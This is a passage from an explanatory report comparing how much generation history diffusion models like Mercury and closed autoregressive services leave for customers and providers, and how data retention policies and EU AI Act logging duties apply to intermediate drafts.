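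An operator with the weights rarely needs to save every probability, because the operator can recompute the probabilities for any pass that matters. This requires running the saved canvas back through the network, together with the cached text before it and an approximate self-conditioning signal built from the candidates saved in the previous pass. Twenty candidates per position should be enough for a close approximation, since eight were enough to maintain the model's scores in tests by Engels and colleagues. A Mercury customer can't recompute the probabilities from saved drafts because the customer doesn't have the network.

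Drafts from Mercury's API would also be small enough to keep. If the server sent 187 drafts of a 1,000-token answer (the upper estimate given earlier for Mercury 3), they would contain at most about 750 KB of text at four bytes per token. Message data would add to this, but the files should compress well once successive drafts share most of their text.

### Comparison with closed autoregressive services

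Customers of closed autoregressive services can't inspect the weights or most of the computation either, but they have a much better record of how an answer was generated. A finished 1,000-token answer, about 4 KB of text, contains every intermediate version as a prefix.

The same retention policy can therefore preserve more of the generation history for one model than for another. OpenAI's *Your data* describes a `store` parameter for two of its API services, though the company ignores this parameter for customers with zero data retention. A provider that stores a finished answer from an autoregressive model also keeps the order in which the model wrote it, whereas one that stores only Mercury's finished answer loses the drafts.

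Some autoregressive services also offer more information about the model's choices. For certain models, for example, OpenAI's chat API can return the log probabilities of the chosen tokens and of up to 20 alternatives at each position. It has also offered a seed setting for repeatable results, but only on a best-effort basis.

The advantage is smaller for reasoning models. Some providers hide the full reasoning and return only a summary, so a customer may see every step of the final answer but not the much longer text that led to it. Neither kind of service then gives the customer a full record. An autoregressive provider that stores the hidden reasoning still has the order in which the model wrote it, while a diffusion provider that stores only the finished reasoning doesn't.

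Recent disputes over data retention concern conversations, not sampler states. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) covered Anthropic's plan to require 30 days of data retention for its most capable models and OpenAI's system intended to detect risks over time without access to sensitive customer data. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Prompts and finished answers are enough to detect that pattern, so even a strict retention rule made for this purpose might not preserve a diffusion model's drafts.

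### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. The requirement probably wouldn't cover a language model assistant that only arranges appointments for a clinic.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it reaches the market, and monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the system's provider, the company that develops it or puts its name on it, to keep these logs. Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, which it must usually keep for at least six months.

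None of the three articles mentions drafts, token probabilities or random seeds. The most natural reading is that an event is something like the system receiving an application, the system returning a score, or a person overriding that score. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must cover the period of use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't require a record of the internal computation even for these systems, so it probably doesn't require one for every pass of a text model.

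An exception could arise if a recruitment tool showed unfinished drafts to the person making the decision. Those drafts could influence the outcome and would be relevant to the system's risks, so the provider would have a stronger reason to log them under Article 12. A company that chose to save drafts could also become obliged to retain them. Article 26 covers logs that the system generates automatically, and if a regulator counted the saved drafts among those logs, the deployer would have to keep them for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, required otherwise.

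Neither duty makes a deployer keep snapshots that exist only briefly on Inception's servers, because the deployer doesn't control them. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. A recruitment company could use this to ask Inception for drafts, but only if it could show that it needed them to meet its own obligations.

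The duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Inception's standard terms also forbid any use that "relates to high-stakes decision making involving individual rights". This ban overlaps with many of the uses the Act classifies as high-risk, so a company would probably need a separate agreement with Inception before it could use Mercury for one of them and have any logs to keep.
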